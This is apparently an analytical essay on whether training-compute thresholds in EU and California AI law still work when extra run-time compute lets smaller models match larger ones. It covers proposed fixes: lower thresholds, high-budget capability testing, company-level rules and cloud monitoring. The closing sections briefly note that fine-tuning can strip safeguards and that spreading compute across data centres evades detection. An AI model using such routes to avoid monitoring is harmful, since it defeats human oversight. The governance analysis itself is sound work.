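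The 10^25 FLOP threshold now covers too many models, even as a filter. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, so the standard rises every year and the fixed compute threshold falls further behind it. Training Grok 4 in 2025 used about 50 times the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

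California's definition of a frontier model requires more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models are below that threshold, so the definition excludes some of the most capable models of the year. Better algorithms probably explain much of this, but the threshold would miss some capable models even if algorithms had not improved, because users can also make up for less training with more run-time compute.

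### Ord's argument

Ord made this case in his February 2025 essay for Forethought. The argument has four premises:

1. Threshold laws separate models that could be dangerous from models that couldn't, and leave the second group mostly alone.
2. More run-time compute can improve a model's performance without changing its training compute.
3. The improvement can be worth several OOMs of training. With 4 OOMs more run-time compute, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27.
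4. Someone could afford this, because they would need it for only a few important tasks.

If all four hold, a model well below a threshold could become as powerful as models above it.

Ample evidence supports the second premise, and the fourth is easy to check. If a task normally takes 10^15 FLOP, 10,000 times as much is 10^19 FLOP, which would cost about $28 at the price Davidson used in 2023.

The third premise is the weakest. It applies Ord's 0.7 rule across almost three orders of magnitude of training compute, but there is little evidence that run-time compute can replace more than one for language models. Even if the trade-off held over that range, at the rates of 2 to 2.6 estimated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 10^24 FLOP model would perform like one trained with about 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

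Ord thought laboratories were quickly raising the point at which extra run-time compute stops helping. His example was o3, which had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't show how much either improves with more compute. The ARC Prize tested o3 at two settings, one of which used 172 times as much compute as the other.

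But the conclusion doesn't depend on a jump to 10^27. A saving of 1 OOM in training compute is enough for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to match one trained at the EU threshold, or for one trained with 10^25 to match one trained at California's. At exchange rates of 1.4 to 2.6, this would take 25 to 400 times the usual run-time compute. Ord's argument is therefore fairly strong for models up to 1 OOM below a threshold and speculative for models further below it.

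Ord was more cautious in his October 2025 revision. His February essay had a section on "breaking" the strategy of governing by compute thresholds, and he later changed the word to "complicate". He kept the example of 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP but added that the problem doesn't necessarily mean regulators should abandon thresholds, because models with more training can use extra run-time compute too, and the most capable models will probably still rely on a great deal of compute.

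### Do better-trained models stay ahead?

In the August 2026 analysis for MIRI, Ruiloba Portilla concluded that training-compute thresholds "remain a viable governance instrument", mainly because better-trained models scored higher at every token budget and scores eventually levelled off. If that continues, training compute limits how much a model can gain at run time.

The first finding is good evidence that training compute still helps rank models, at least when they all have the same run-time budget. But it rests on averages for groups of models, and a law has to classify individual ones. In the same data, models with less training catch up by using more tokens, which is the kind of substitution that worries Ord.

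The evidence for a ceiling is weaker. Ruiloba Portilla found that the token budget at which scores peaked had generally grown over time. The analysis used mostly science and maths benchmarks and left out repeated sampling, which has given small models some of their largest gains. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the public data are too sparse to tell whether returns are diminishing more slowly than before.

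Ord and Ruiloba Portilla also have different aims in mind for a threshold. If a law is meant to find the most capable models, it matters that better-trained models stay ahead. But if it is meant to find every model that could help someone break into a power company's network, a weaker model that succeeds after 100 times as much work is just as relevant. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reply similarly to the objection that the base model still limits what extra run-time compute can achieve. They argue that the best models may stay at the frontier, but more people can do dangerous things with cheaper models as those improve.

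Goemans and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own draft solutions. Training a model of that size on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reported for the Qwen3 family, takes about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold.

### Lowering the threshold

One fix is to lower the threshold by the amount of training compute that run-time compute can replace. If that amount is one order of magnitude, the EU threshold would fall from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, would then be above the threshold, but Qwen3-4B would still be just below it.

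MIRI has proposed stricter compute limits for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22 FLOP. It would also ban post-training, such as reinforcement learning, above 10^23 FLOP.

A lower threshold covers many ordinary models. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a language model with only 1 billion parameters, trained with 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A regulator using a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have to examine models not much larger than this. Raising the EU's threshold would remove unremarkable models from the list, but it would also exempt more models that can reach a dangerous level with extra run-time compute.

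Ord suggested two tiers, one for all models above 10^26 FLOP and one for models above 10^24 FLOP trained to use a lot of run-time compute. The second tier would have been narrow in 2024. Now that reasoning training is common, it would include most serious models above 10^24 FLOP, so it would work much like a lower threshold.

Another company can also add the reasoning training later. Under the Commission's rules, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. R1's reasoning training used about 20% of its pretraining compute, so a company that added the same share to an open-weight model would stay under that limit.

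### Testing with more run-time compute

Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that regulators should also govern run-time settings. It gives three reasons: models below the training-compute threshold can match leading ones, safety tests with a fixed amount of run-time compute miss what a model can do with more, and outsiders often can't see a model's reasoning or trust that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

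DeepSeek-R1 is the main example of how the EU's threshold can miss a leading model. It matched o1's reported performance with about a third of the training compute needed to reach the threshold. This doesn't show that extra run-time compute was the reason, because o1 also reasons at length before it answers.

Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set per call, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep records of the reasoning in high-risk uses. The EU could add these requirements to its Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Ord notes that the code already requires developers to account for run-time compute.

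Tests at high budgets address the problem most directly, since they can reveal a dangerous capability however the model acquired it. They are also affordable. AISI paid about $10 for each long run in its hacking tests, so 500 runs would cost about $5,000. Even 100 times that would be a small expense for a company that trains frontier models.

But a limit on each call is a poor guide to what an agent can do over hundreds of calls, as McFadyen and colleagues' results on Humanity's Last Exam showed. A useful test has to set a budget for the whole task. Goemans and colleagues describe such a standard, in which developers ask what someone with a given amount of money and time could get the model to do.

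Caparelli Piochi also writes that the combined run-time compute of agents can far exceed the compute used in training. This can be true of all a model's tasks added together, but not of a typical single task. If R1 made 500 calls of 32,000 tokens each on one task, it would use about 10^18 FLOP, around a three-millionth of its training compute. Testing one task at a high budget therefore takes much less compute than the comparison suggests.

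Ord suggests that regulators could eventually replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds that assume a large run-time budget. The EU could do this through its power to designate models, but he says California's law wouldn't allow it. Regulators would still need a way to choose which models to test, because they can't test them all. Tests before release also miss methods that users invent afterwards, and an open-weight model has no maximum run-time budget, because anyone can download it and run it for as long as they like.

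### Regulating the company

A law could instead apply to any company above a certain size or level of spending, whatever compute it used for each model. This would cover the Claude models below 10^26 FLOP. It could also cover models that a laboratory keeps to itself. Ord worries that companies might use run-time compute to generate training data, build much stronger models and not release them, and points out that the EU threshold requires oversight only once a model is on the market. (The Commission's FAQ says that this includes some internal uses, such as processes essential to a service the company sells.)

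California's revenue test applies only to companies that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, and it reduces the duties of the smaller companies in that group. To cover capable models trained with less compute, lawmakers would have to apply a revenue or spending test on its own.

Such a test would miss a small company with an unusually good model, and anyone who runs an open-weight model privately. A threshold on research spending would include well-funded companies that don't have much revenue yet, but probably not a group that spends $1 million on reasoning training, as DeepSeek did for R1. Goemans and colleagues add that strict entry requirements may protect established companies from competition, and that internal safety procedures can become mere paperwork.

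### Regulating large-scale use

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including run-time compute in any measure of what a model can do. The difficulty, Ord explains, is that a combined threshold would apply to dangerous uses rather than dangerous objects, as training-compute thresholds do. A model has one training-compute figure, but each user can choose a different run-time budget. If the EU combined the two with Ord's 0.7 rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would cross the threshold whenever someone gave it about 27 times the usual run-time compute. The developer of an open-weight model could not know when this happened.

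Lawmakers could put the duty on cloud companies, which know how much compute each customer rents. Goemans and colleagues discuss identity checks, automated searches for signs of misuse, and alerts for unusual patterns of computing. They think these would work best together, but warn of serious privacy and legal obstacles. They also doubt that every dangerous use would need enough compute to stand out.

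The amounts of compute support that doubt. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 10^19 FLOP to process 50 million tokens. At the speed Davidson assumed for an A100, that takes one chip 28 hours. A thousand such attempts would need a thousand chips for a little over a day, which is an ordinary order for a large cloud company. A run of 10^25 FLOP would be much easier to notice, since it would occupy 10,000 of the same chips for almost four months. Ord also points out that customers can spread run-time compute across several data centres more easily than they can spread a training run.

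Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI at run time and found that the technology for 15 of them was already in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and people who fine-tune a model can remove its built-in safeguards. Rules on large-scale use are better suited to a company that runs millions of agents through a commercial cloud, because the provider can see the company's total use even if each task is small.
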